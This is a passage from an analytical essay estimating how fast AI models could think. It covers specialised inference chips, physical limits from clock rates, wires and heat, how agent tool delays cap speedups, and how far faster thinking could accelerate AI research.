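With 72 GPUs, the wafer's bandwidth advantage is smaller than its claimed speed advantage, so faster reading can't fully explain the claimed speedup. The measured speeds for K2.6 give an unaccelerated share of 15% instead of 3%. The choice of GPU model matters much less. Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, claims 5,400 times the bandwidth of a GB300, an older GPU than Rubin, but this leaves the share at 3.3%, because the share is always close to one divided by the speedup once the bandwidth ratio is in the thousands.

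GPUs also don't spend 97% of their time reading weights when they serve a single user. TileRT made a tenth as many passes through GLM-5.1 as memory bandwidth would allow, which suggests that reading took about a tenth of the time. To be 30 times faster than such a system, a wafer would have to cut the other nine tenths of the time by a factor of about 27. It may well achieve some of this, since it avoids most of the exchanges between chips and the gaps between kernels that slow GPUs down.

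### The price of speed

Even without special hardware, generating text faster for each user takes more computing time per token. In one GPU configuration that Shan and colleagues describe, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the output of each GPU from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. Each token therefore took about 30 times as much GPU time for a tenfold gain in speed.

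Specialised chips make high speeds cheaper, but the smallest useful system is very large. Xie and colleagues estimate that the 40 wafers needed to run DeepSeek V4 Pro would cost over $20 million and draw a megawatt. If 256 requests share the system, each uses about $80,000 of equipment and 4 kilowatts. An HC1 card draws about 250 watts, but it runs a model with 1/200 as many weights.

Operators can reduce the cost by giving some of the work to GPUs. In November 2026 Cerebras began using AMD's GPUs to process prompts for its public GPT-OSS-120B service, so that its wafers only had to generate the replies. Talpade reports that this produced five times as much text per megawatt without slowing any conversation. This division of work may help explain why Cerebras advertises up to ten times the throughput per watt for its "CS-4 solution", while Xie and colleagues expect at best a slight improvement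 in performance per watt from the CS-4 itself.

A system that includes specialised chips is harder to adapt when demand changes. A company with only GPUs can use software to move them between reading and writing, or between cheap and fast services, from hour to hour. With specialised chips, it has to decide how much hardware to devote to each job when it places the order. Shan and colleagues argue that the wrong choice leaves either expensive machines idle or premium customers unserved.

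Capacity is also scarce. Cerebras offered K2.6 only to business customers, and James Wang, the company's director of product marketing, said serving it left no room for six other large models. OpenAI at first limited its fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of customers.

Prices for fast services vary widely. Wang describes Cerebras's prices as in the middle to upper range of what GPU services charge, but says the company won't compete with services that run K2.6 at 20 tokens per second on cheap GPUs. According to *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (Edwards, 2026), Anthropic charges a premium for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that runs at about 2.5 times the standard 68 tokens per second. The Kaitchup puts the cost of Llama 3.1 8B on the HC1 at less than a cent per million tokens, compared with Cerebras's price of 10 cents.

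A faster model also costs more per hour of use, because customers pay by the token. At GPT-5.6 Sol's standard price of $20 per million output tokens, an hour of continuous writing at 54 tokens per second costs about $4. At 750 tokens per second, the same hour would produce about 14 times as much text and cost $54, even without a premium for speed.

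## What clock rates, wires and heat allow

The largest claims about speed superintelligence compare one tick of a chip's clock, which takes about a nanosecond, with the firing of a neuron, which takes milliseconds. Neither event completes a useful step of thinking. A fairer comparison would count the clock ticks in such a step, and the HC1's published speed gives a rough estimate of that number.

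### How much a chip does in a tick

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil counts the clock ticks that operations take on an A100 GPU. Its clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second, but reading from the nearest cache (a small, fast memory on the chip) takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next one takes 200 to 350. Any matrix multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds, or about 6,300 ticks, including the time to start a kernel. A multiplication that comes close to the advertised arithmetic rate takes about 100 microseconds, or 141,000 ticks. Erdil's estimate of 50 tokens per second assumes 200 of these longer multiplications in a row for each token.

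The longer time applies only if the operator wants to keep the arithmetic circuits busy. At 4.5 microseconds each, the same 200 multiplications take 0.9 milliseconds, which would give about 1,100 tokens per second if enough GPUs shared each matrix and exchanged results instantly. Later systems ran much faster than 50 tokens per second by accepting lower utilisation. TileRT serves one request at a time on eight GPUs. Xie and colleagues write that Cerebras's wafers suit small batches and compete only at high speed and low throughput.

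Erdil also calculates that if the brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and a pass through a large model takes 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup>, the brain could in principle run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. This figure measures throughput and ignores the delay from steps that must happen in sequence. A neuron needs about a millisecond to reset, so 200 sequential steps for each token would take a brain at least 0.2 seconds. That limits it to at most 5 tokens per second, which is about human reading speed.

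One commenter replied that Erdil's objection applies equally to neurons, because a single firing doesn't complete a useful thought either. This seems right, so both sides of the ratio need a correction, and the corrections could partly cancel.

### One multiplier for every weight

Another commenter, an engineer who works on hardware for running AI models, proposed copying the layout of the brain, which has separate hardware for each connection. A GPU reuses the same multipliers for one weight after another. By the commenter's count, an H100 has about 564,000 multipliers. Giving each of 175 billion weights its own multiplier would take as much silicon as 310,000 H100s, and the result would run one to two million times faster than a brain whose neurons work at 1 to 2 kHz. The count uses the H100's 8-bit arithmetic rate, and the 16-bit weights in the comment would need twice as much silicon.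 At $2 an hour per H100, the 8-bit version would cost about $620,000 an hour.

Erdil answered that signals would take too long to cross such a device. A chip with 10<sup>15</sup> multipliers would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes over 3 microseconds to travel one kilometre, so if a signal had to cross the chip on every tick, the clock could not run much faster than 300 kHz. That is 300 times the speed of a 1 kHz neuron, not a million times. The device for 175 billion weights would cover only about 250 square metres. Light would cross its 16-metre width in 53 nanoseconds, which limits a shared clock to 19 MHz.

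The engineer countered that nobody would build it with one shared clock. Designers would spread the multipliers over perhaps 10,000 chips, put each layer on its own cluster, and connect the clusters with optical links. Erdil pointed out, correctly, that extra ticks spent on communication delay each token just as a slower clock would. But putting each layer in one place also shortens the signal's path. If 96 layers share the 250 square metres, each cluster is about 1.6 metres wide, so a signal that crosses every cluster once travels 156 metres in about half a microsecond. Crossing the whole device for every layer would take 5 microseconds.

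Signal travel time therefore doesn't rule out a million-fold speedup, at least for a model of that size. The proposal's weaker assumption is that each layer needs only ten clock ticks, one for the multiplications and nine for everything else. Even with so few ticks, the engineer calculated that reacting a million times faster than a human would take a clock of 6 to 10 GHz.

### 1,800 ticks per layer

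Taalas has since built something close to the engineer's proposal. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, as saying that a single transistor in the HC1 chip stores a four-bit weight and multiplies by it. Taalas keeps the method secret.

At 17,000 tokens per second and 32 layers, the HC1 spends about 1.8 microseconds on each layer. Taalas hasn't published its clock rate, but 1 GHz is a reasonable guess. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar chip, designed for a model with 120 billion weights, whose layout passed its timing checks at 1 GHz. At that rate, the HC1 would take about 1,800 ticks per layer, 180 times the engineer's allowance.

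If one layer counts as one spike, the HC1 is still about 5,400 times faster than a neuron that fires 100 times a second. That is roughly half of Yudkowsky and Soares's figure of 10,000, which allows 1,000 operations in a row for each spike and assumes a machine does them in a microsecond. The two figures are this close partly by luck, since nobody knows how many layers equal one spike.

Arithmetic can account for very few of the 1,800 ticks. Reiner Pope, a chip designer who runs the start-up MatX, tells Patel in the interview *Reiner Pope* that a basic circuit takes perhaps 10 picoseconds and that 10 to 30 of them fit in a row within one tick. One such circuit, the full adder, can turn three numbers into two with the same total. A chip with enough adders can reduce 4,096 numbers to two in 20 rounds, or 0.2 nanoseconds, and then add the last two normally. Two ticks should be enough for the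 whole sum, including the multiplication and a safety margin.

Moving the numbers takes longer. StationLM's *Reiner Pope of MatX on accelerating AI with transformer-optimized chips* quotes Pope saying that a signal needs "maybe 100 clock cycles" to cross a chip. The HC1 is about 28 millimetres wide. If each layer takes up a thirty-second of the chip's area, the layer's patch is about 5 millimetres wide and a signal crosses it in about 18 ticks. A layer of this model has about nine steps that collect data from across the patch: four multiplications by weights, two steps that compare and combine earlier tokens, and three that rescale the results. Nine crossings and nine sums take about 180 ticks.

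That leaves some 1,600 ticks unexplained. One likely cause is that designers reuse circuits to save space. In Liu, Chen and colleagues' design, numbers arrive one bit at a time, so every extra bit of precision adds another tick. The chip counts how many incoming bits are paired with each of the 16 possible weight values and multiplies only the 16 counts. This needs far less silicon than 2,880 separate multipliers but takes longer.

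Attention can also take many ticks. Each chip in the same design can process 32 stored keys and values per tick. Because of how the chips divide the text, a layer that attends to the whole text needs one tick for every 64 earlier tokens. A text of 2,048 tokens takes 32 ticks, and one of 131,072 tokens takes 2,048 ticks. Taalas ran its speed test with prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens, so attention probably wasn't the main delay in that test.

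Designers could remove much of this waiting with more adders, more attention circuits and a layout that keeps related circuits close together, but the steps would still have to run in order, and numbers would still have to be brought together before they could be added. Building the weights into the chip doesn't by itself make a single conversation fast. Liu, Chen and colleagues' simulated system produces 249,960 tokens per second in total, but it handles up to 216 conversations at once. With all 216 in progress, each would get about 1,160 tokens per second, less than a tenth of the HC1's speed.

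### Why clocks stopped getting faster

A higher clock rate doesn't always shorten a chain of steps. Pope explains that designers can cut a long stretch of logic in half and put a register, a small storage circuit, in the middle. The clock can then tick twice as often, so the chip starts twice as many calculations per second. But each calculation takes slightly longer than before, because it needs two ticks instead of one and the register adds a small delay. Speeding up a single chain of thought requires circuits that switch faster.

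Until the mid-2000s they did, with every new generation of chips. The reason was a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. Most of a chip's power goes on charging and discharging tiny capacitances each time a bit changes, so

*power ≈ capacitance × voltage<sup>2</sup> × clock rate*

Shrinking a transistor to 70% of its width also cuts its capacitance and operating voltage to about 70%, and lets it switch about 1.4 times as fast. Its power falls by half (0.7 × 0.7<sup>2</sup> × 1.4). Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the chip gets faster without getting hotter.

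Chip voltages stopped falling around 2005, because at lower voltages the transistors leaked too much current when they were off. If the voltage is fixed and transistors shrink so that twice as many fit in the same area, each one uses as much power as before at the higher clock rate, so the heat from each square centimetre doubles. Manufacturers therefore held clock rates at a few gigahertz and added more processors. Carver Mead, a pioneer of chip design, had already told Youngblood (2000) that raising the clock rate mostly produced heat, and that new parallel designs could gain a factor of 10,000. Parallelism did bring large gains, but mainly in throughput.

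Transistors still get a little faster with each generation. According to SemiAnalysis, the N2 process from TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer, offers 15% more speed or 30% less power. At 15% per generation, a tenfold increase in speed would take 16 or 17 generations.

Cerebras's CS-4 runs the CS-3's wafer at twice the clock rate and uses roughly twice the power. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026) puts the power at about 54 kilowatts per wafer, up from 27, while Xie and colleagues' figures imply about 43, up from 23. This is a good result, because faster switching normally needs a higher voltage, and if the voltage had to double along with the clock rate, the chip would use eight times the power.

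Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) says that the CS-4 delivers nearly twice the CS-3's power at almost the same voltage. The company placed the power converters half a millimetre from the wafer, compared with about 50 millimetres in ordinary GPU systems, so less energy turns into heat between them. Evidently the CS-3's transistors could already switch at the CS-4's higher rate, but the system lacked the power supply and cooling this required. If the next doubling of the switching rate needed eight times the power, each wafer would draw at least 340 kilowatts.

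### Wires and the speed of light

Smaller transistors switch faster, but thinner wires carry signals more slowly. A wire's resistance and capacitance both grow with its length, so its delay grows with the square of the length. Designers break up long wires with amplifiers called repeaters, which make the delay proportional to length, at very roughly 0.1 nanoseconds per millimetre. At that rate a signal crosses a 28-millimetre chip in about 3 nanoseconds. Pope's figure of 100 ticks is much longer, presumably because registers and switches along the way add delay.

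Light would cross the same chip thirty times faster than the wire. The next table gives the times for larger distances too.

| Distance | Example | Time for light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 28 millimetres | A large chip | 0.1 nanoseconds |
| 215 millimetres | A Cerebras wafer | 0.7 nanoseconds |
| 10 metres | A large room | 33 nanoseconds |
| 1 kilometre | Erdil's two-square-kilometre chip | 3,300 nanoseconds |

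Today's systems are far from this limit. An exchange between neighbouring GPUs takes at least 1.4 microseconds, long enough for light to travel 420 metres. Patel and Singh report that Groq's older chips ran Llama 70B at about 300 tokens per second on around 576 chips in nine racks. Light crosses nine racks in roughly 20 nanoseconds, so even two crossings in each of the model's 80 layers would take only 0.1% of the time per token.

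At the most extreme speeds, the distance between chips matters. A model running at a million times human reading speed has 190 nanoseconds per pass, in which light travels 57 metres. If the model has 100 layers and two exchanges in each, the chips can be no more than 28 centimetres apart, even if everything else happens instantly, so they would have to fit inside a box rather than be spread across a data centre.

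### Heat

Packing a machine into a small space makes it harder to cool. The figures below are the power of each chip or system divided by its silicon area, so they include some heat from memory and power supplies.

| Chip | Power | Watts per square centimetre |
|---|---|---|
| HC1 | 200 watts | 25 |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues' design (simulated) | 308 watts | 37 |
| CS-3 wafer | 23 to 27 kilowatts | 50 to 58 |
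| H100 | 700 watts | 86 |
| CS-4 wafer | 43 to 54 kilowatts | 93 to 117 |

The total power is less of a problem than how concentrated it is. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* cites an estimate that a CS-4 rack draws about half as much power as comparable racks from AMD and Nvidia.

One commenter under Erdil's post argued from power density that machines could think very fast. A desktop processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre and the brain about 0.01, so silicon can use 100,000 times as much power in the same volume, and engineers usually use extra power to run clocks faster. The comparison suggests that brains are far from any physical speed limit. But silicon reaches that power density only in a layer about a millimetre thick, with a cooler against it. A solid block of such chips the size of a brain would give off about a megawatt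 and melt.

The HC1 runs at about a quarter of the CS-4's heat density, partly because it never has to fetch weights from memory. That leaves it more room for extra heat than most chips have, so Taalas could raise its clock rate somewhat if the circuits can switch faster.

### Stacking, light and superconductors

Stacking chips shortens the wires. If designers cut a 28-millimetre chip into quarters and stacked them, no signal would have to travel more than about 14 millimetres sideways. AMD has sold processors with an extra layer of SRAM since 2022. In 2024 it moved that layer underneath the processor in one of its desktop chips, so that the processor, which runs hotter, would sit next to the cooling system. A stack of four layers as hot as the HC1 would give off about as much heat per square centimetre as a CS-4 wafer, so hardwired chips are better candidates for stacking than GPUs.

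Cerebras's CS-5 is due in 2027, with a target of up to 5,000 tokens per second for the largest models and 10,000 for smaller ones such as Gemma 4 31B. In a later system, the CS-6, Cerebras plans to stack DRAM on its wafers, mainly so that each model needs fewer wafers. Davies and colleagues also modelled stacked DRAM, but neither stacked design has a measured speed yet.

Photonic chips calculate with light. In 2025 Lightelligence demonstrated one that multiplies by a 64 × 64 matrix in a few nanoseconds. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would need 4,096 such units, and electronic circuits would still have to add up their results. Ordinary adders can do the whole sum in about two nanoseconds, so light offers little advantage for the arithmetic. Optical links between chips are more useful because they carry a lot of data over long distances. However, most of the delay between GPUs comes from the electronics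 at each end.

Superconducting circuits have no electrical resistance and can switch in about a picosecond. In 1999 researchers ran a very simple one at 770 GHz. Larger superconducting processors run at tens of gigahertz, which is still about ten times faster than ordinary chips. But they have to be kept within a few degrees of absolute zero and contain far fewer switches than the HC1's 53 billion transistors. Dense superconducting memory is also hard to make. Superconducting logic could reduce the time taken by both arithmetic and signals, so in principle it offers the largest speedup, but it is also the furthest from running a language model.

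In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, Gwern imagines ordinary transistors running at 100 GHz in a pool of coolant. Each clock cycle would last 10 picoseconds. By Pope's estimate, that is enough for only one basic circuit, with no time left for the register or the wires, so cooling alone can't make 100 GHz workable.

### A floor for one pass

These figures give a rough minimum for the time of one pass through a hardwired model. The estimate assumes:

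- ordinary transistors at 1 GHz, and enough circuits that no step waits for another to finish with them
- short texts, one token per pass, and no time for choosing the token
- two nanoseconds of arithmetic per step, plus the time for a signal to cross the part of the chip that holds the layer

Llama 3.1 8B fits on one chip and takes nine steps per layer. Kimi K2.6 would need about one chip for each of its 61 layers. Its compressed attention and choice of experts add multiplications, so it takes roughly 15 steps per layer. Moving data to the next chip takes 50 nanoseconds, a delay the Anton computers have achieved.

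| Model | Time to cross a whole chip | Time per pass | Tokens per second | Multiple of reading speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 nanoseconds | 6 microseconds | 180,000 | 33,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 nanoseconds | 0.7 microseconds | 1.4 million | 260,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100 nanoseconds | 96 microseconds | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3 nanoseconds | 8 microseconds | 130,000 | 25,000 |

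The slower rows use Pope's figure for crossing a chip, and the faster rows use wires with only repeaters on them. The HC1 takes 59 microseconds per pass, ten times as long as the slower estimate for its model. For DeepSeek-R1, which resembles K2.6, The Kaitchup reports that Taalas simulated a speed of about 12,000 tokens per second, or 83 microseconds per pass. This is close to the slower estimate for K2.6, although the simulation probably involves different delays.

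All four numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Even so, a pass of 19 microseconds, which would give ten thousand times human reading speed, looks physically possible for a model with a trillion weights. A million times human reading speed would require a pass of 0.19 microseconds, about a fortieth of the faster estimate for K2.6. Drafting several tokens per pass would close part of that gap.

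Heat is a bigger obstacle for the small model than for the large one. If the HC1 draws 200 watts to serve one user, each token takes about 12 millijoules. At 1.4 million tokens per second, the chip would give off 16 kilowatts, or about 2,000 watts per square centimetre. To match the heat density of a CS-4 wafer, its designers would have to cut the energy per token about twentyfold. K2.6 uses four times as many weights per token, but its 61 chips would work in turn. At 130,000 tokens per second and the same energy per weight, each chip would average only about 100 watts.

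## From faster tokens to faster finished work

People use tokens to get finished work, such as a repaired program, a legal brief or the result of an experiment. They increasingly give such jobs to an agent, a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model reasons, calls a tool such as a web search or a set of software tests, reads the result and reasons again. A faster model shortens only part of this loop, because the rest of the time is spent waiting for the tools.

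### What an agent waits for

*Exstill* (2026) gives the example of a customer service agent running a small model on one GPU. At two milliseconds per token, a turn of a thousand tokens takes two to three seconds, and a case with fifteen turns takes about half a minute, plus the time spent waiting for tools and the customer's replies. Every turn adds its full delay because a tool can't start until the model has finished reasoning and written out the whole request, whereas a person in a chat can start reading while the model is still writing.

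*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. The average request took 4.3 minutes and involved about nine calls to the model and eleven to tools.

The median Codex call to the model produced only 184 tokens, which takes 3 seconds at the median writing speed of 61 tokens per second. Before the first token appeared, there was a delay of about 3.1 seconds while the service processed the prompt and found capacity for the request. At 750 tokens per second, the writing would take a quarter of a second. If the delay stayed the same, the whole call would take 3.3 seconds instead of 6.1, so writing twelve times faster would make the call less than twice as fast.

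Then the tool has to run. Most tool calls in these sessions finished within seconds, but the 4% that lasted more than a minute took up 85% of all tool time. With Codex, almost a fifth of the time between a tool request and its result was not spent running the tool. Zhu and colleagues suspect that some of it was spent waiting for someone to approve a command.

### The Ultrafast tests

The best evidence on finished work comes from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offered at standard speed and in Ultrafast mode, which runs on Cerebras's wafers. On 31 July 2026, Cerebras ran both versions on GDPval, a set of tasks from professional work. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, reports that Ultrafast completed the work 5.6 times faster with no loss of quality. Cerebras sells the hardware and ran the tests itself, but the comparison is fair in design because both versions used the same model,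 agent software (Codex) and reasoning setting.

Amdahl's law again gives the share of the original time that did not speed up. OpenAI's figures put Ultrafast at up to 750 tokens per second, 14 times the standard rate of about 54. With *p* as the share of time that got faster,

*1/5.6 = (1 − p) + p/14*

so *p* is 88.5%, and the other 11.5% of the time stayed as it was.

Artificial Analysis measured a much higher standard rate, 112 tokens per second at the medium reasoning setting that Cerebras used. At that rate, Ultrafast is only 6.7 times as fast, and 3.4% of the time did not speed up. But Artificial Analysis took this measurement after OpenAI had released a successor, when the service may have been less busy. *The Sol Also Rises*, a commentary from around the model's launch, put even Codex's fast mode at about 100 tokens per second, so the lower standard rate may be more accurate for July.

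| | Standard rate of 54 tokens per second | Standard rate of 112 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the original time that did not speed up | 11.5% | 3.4% |
| The same delays as a share of Ultrafast's time | 65% | 19% |
| Speedup on GDPval at 1,500 tokens per second | 6.8 | 9.4 |
| Speedup at 53,000 tokens per second | 8.6 | 27 |
| Ceiling | 8.7 | 29 |

A model that wrote at ten thousand times human reading speed would therefore finish these tasks about 9 to 27 times as fast as the standard service, if nothing else changed. The true share of fixed delays may be smaller than either estimate, because 750 tokens per second is a maximum and the average speed was probably lower.

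Cerebras also compared Sol Ultrafast with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Sol took 11 hours and 11 minutes, and Fable took 78 hours and 27 minutes, seven times as long. The two models have similar ability, with Sol scoring one point below Fable on the general index in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026). However, the two runs used different agent software on different days, and the models may write very different amounts to answer the same question.

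Er puts Ultrafast's writing speed at 11 times Fable's. If each model took the questions one at a time, Sol spent 16 seconds on each and Fable 113. At those speeds, Sol could have written about 12,000 tokens per question and Fable about 7,700. Sol may have written more, or fixed delays may have used up some of its 16 seconds. We can't tell which from the totals, so this test is much weaker evidence about speed than the GDPval test.

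### How agents' time divides

GDPval tasks mostly end in documents and spreadsheets, so the agent probably had little to wait for. Several groups with no stake in Cerebras's results have measured other kinds of work. *SPORK* (2026) timed agents that queried business databases, searched the web or browsed it at length. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) compared different agent programs and found the longest waits on command-line tasks. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Code with two models on 144 software repairs. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gave agents a fixed amount of time for work that involved running a lot of code.

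The last column shows how much faster each job would be if the model took no time at all.

| Work | Measured by | Share of time spent outside the model | Largest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying business databases | *SPORK* | 16% | 6.3 |
| Questions that need web searches | *SPORK* | 19% | 5.3 |
| Long web browsing | *SPORK* | 37% | 2.7 |
| Various agents and tasks (tools only) | *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* | 13 to 48% | 2.1 to 7.7 |
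| Everyday programming requests | Zhu and colleagues | 60% | 1.7 |
| Software repairs, including start-up | Zheng and colleagues | 55 to 60% | 1.7 to 1.8 |
| Timed work with a lot of code to run | *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* | 54 to 73% | 1.4 to 1.9 |

*Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) also finds that, on the tasks it tested, agents spend most of their time running the model, and that most of this time goes to generating output rather than reading prompts. Tools took up a larger share of the time on web questions and command-line work.

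For everyday programming, the same fourteenfold increase in speed would cut the average request from 4.3 minutes to about 2.7, a speedup of only 1.6 times. But requests vary widely. The median request took 38 seconds, and the median tool time was 0.3 seconds. Most requests would finish much sooner with a faster model, while a small number with very slow tools would hardly change.

The shares in the table also overstate how much of the waiting is fixed. Some "tools" are other AI agents, which a faster model would speed up too. These agents accounted for 17% of tool time for one of the models that Zheng and colleagues tested. In the same study, start-up took 31 to 48% of the total time, and most of it was spent preparing the isolated environment in which the agent worked. A company could prepare these environments in advance.

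Agents may also use extra speed to do more instead of finishing sooner. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, the smallest of three Qwen models generated text fastest and used its time for more, shorter steps. In the longer runs, it took a median of 36 steps, compared with 24 for the two larger models.

People cause the longest waits. Zhu and colleagues found that agents spent 92% of total session time waiting for their users, including times when developers left them idle for hours or days. The average session lasted 8.2 hours, and an instantaneous model would have shortened it by only 16 minutes. Even with each idle gap capped at one hour, waiting for the user took up 64% of the time.

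A faster agent might shorten these gaps, because users who wait several minutes tend to start something else. Er quotes Jeffrey Wang, an OpenAI researcher, who says tasks on Ultrafast finish before there is time to switch to other work.

### Cutting the waiting

Suppose a task takes an hour, with 48 minutes of thinking and 12 minutes of waiting. If the model becomes 14 times faster, the task takes 15.4 minutes, a speedup of 3.9. However fast the model gets, the task can't take less than 12 minutes, so the speedup can't exceed five.

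This ceiling holds only if the waiting time stays the same. If engineers also cut the waits to 3 minutes, the task takes 6.4 minutes, and the speedup is 9.3. In Zhu and colleagues' data, removing only the tool calls that lasted more than a minute would reduce tool time from 60% to 9% of the original task time and raise the ceiling from 1.7 to 11. Agents could also run more tools at once, since they averaged only 1.2 calls per step.

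Another method is to start tools before the model calls them. *SPORK* proposes a way to do this, noting that ordinary speculative decoding makes the model write faster but doesn't start its tools any earlier. Software can predict the next tool call, much as a draft model predicts the next token, and run it while the model is still reasoning. A wrong prediction does little harm if the tool only fetches a web page, but it can do more if the tool sends an email or deletes a file.

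Starting each tool early helps less as models get faster, because there is less thinking time to overlap with the waiting. In the example, the fast model thinks for 3.4 minutes, so perfect overlap would cut the task from 15.4 minutes to 12. Getting below 12 minutes requires either faster tools or software that predicts several tool calls ahead and runs them at the same time.

A fast model can also choose a plan that involves less waiting. During a 30-second test, a model could write about 1,600 tokens at 54 tokens per second, 22,500 at 750, and 1.6 million at 53,000. The faster the model, the more it makes sense to check the code by reasoning about it first and run the test only when it is likely to pass. Today's agents often run tests repeatedly instead. In at least 85% of Zheng and colleagues' runs, the agent ran the same test command three or more times in a row, and these repeats took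 7% of the total time for one model and 21% for the other.

### Experiments as a bottleneck

In research, the waits can last weeks. Suppose a biology project takes twenty rounds, each with two weeks of thinking and two weeks of growing cells, or 80 weeks in all. A researcher who thinks a hundred times faster would need just over 40 weeks, because the cells grow no faster. But this researcher could also do ten times as much thinking in each round, in about a day and a half. If better planning reduced the number of rounds from twenty to five, the project would take 11 weeks. That is a speedup of about seven, although Amdahl's law limits the speedup to two if the project still takes twenty rounds.

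The main dispute is over how far thought can replace experiments, particularly in research on AI itself, where the experiments are computer programs and the scarce resource is computing power. OpenAI says its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning, and that Ultrafast is beginning to allow several rounds in one working day. This can work if most of the overnight run is spent generating text. If the experiment consists of training another model, Ultrafast doesn't speed up the training.

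Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that ideas and computing power each limit the value of the other. Researchers without computing power can't find out which of their ideas work, and computing power is of no use without ideas to test. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research:

*rate of software progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × computing power<sup>0.45</sup>*

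Labour here includes work by both people and AIs. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt describes a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" as help from AI worth as much as having staff do everything, including meetings, four times faster. He thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were already providing that much. By the formula, a fourfold acceleration would speed up progress by a factor of 4<sup>0.55</sup>, or 2.1, if computing power stayed the same.

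The next table compares the formula with the stricter assumption that researchers spend 45% of their time waiting for experiments and can't shorten the wait.

| Increase in the speed of research labour | Increase in progress, Greenblatt's formula | Increase with fixed experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 10 times | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 times | 45 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 times | 160 | 2.2 |

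The two columns are similar for small speedups, so evidence from today's laboratories can hardly distinguish between them, but they differ enormously for large ones. Greenblatt's formula has no ceiling, because it assumes that more thought can always partly make up for a shortage of experiments. That seems doubtful at a speedup of ten thousand times, since a researcher would at some point run out of useful things to think about before seeing the next result. The column with fixed experiments is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that a faster thinker would run exactly the same experiments.

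Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers about how advanced AI would affect their work. The researchers named limited computing power for large experiments as a possible bottleneck. They also saw ways to get more from the same machines: removing subtle bugs, watching every experiment closely, stopping hopeless ones early and designing each to be as informative as possible. Some thought these savings would be small, and others thought they could be very large.

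The interviews suggest that AI would speed up small experiments more than large ones, because most of the effort in a small experiment goes into writing the code. It is less clear whether many small experiments could replace a large one. Some algorithms work well at large scale but not at small scale, so testing only small versions would miss them.

Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could improve, is more optimistic about overcoming these limits. In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, he suggests that AI able to automate all AI research might make software progress ten times faster. He says that expensive experiments, the time needed to train new models and the growing difficulty of finding improvements could prevent this, but he considers none of them decisive. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes a similar disagreement between people who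 expect better software alone to produce several years of progress in one year and people who expect a shortage of computing power or harder problems to stop the acceleration.

The most detailed evidence from inside a laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. This measures the company's overall pace of progress, which depends on its staff, computing power, and the number and quality of its AI agents. It doesn't show how fast any one agent thinks, or how much of the gain came from agents thinking faster.

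The estimate is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. Lorica also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That is some evidence against a hard limit close to today's pace, but a twofold acceleration with growing computing power is weak evidence about a researcher who thinks a thousand times faster and has to share the same machines.
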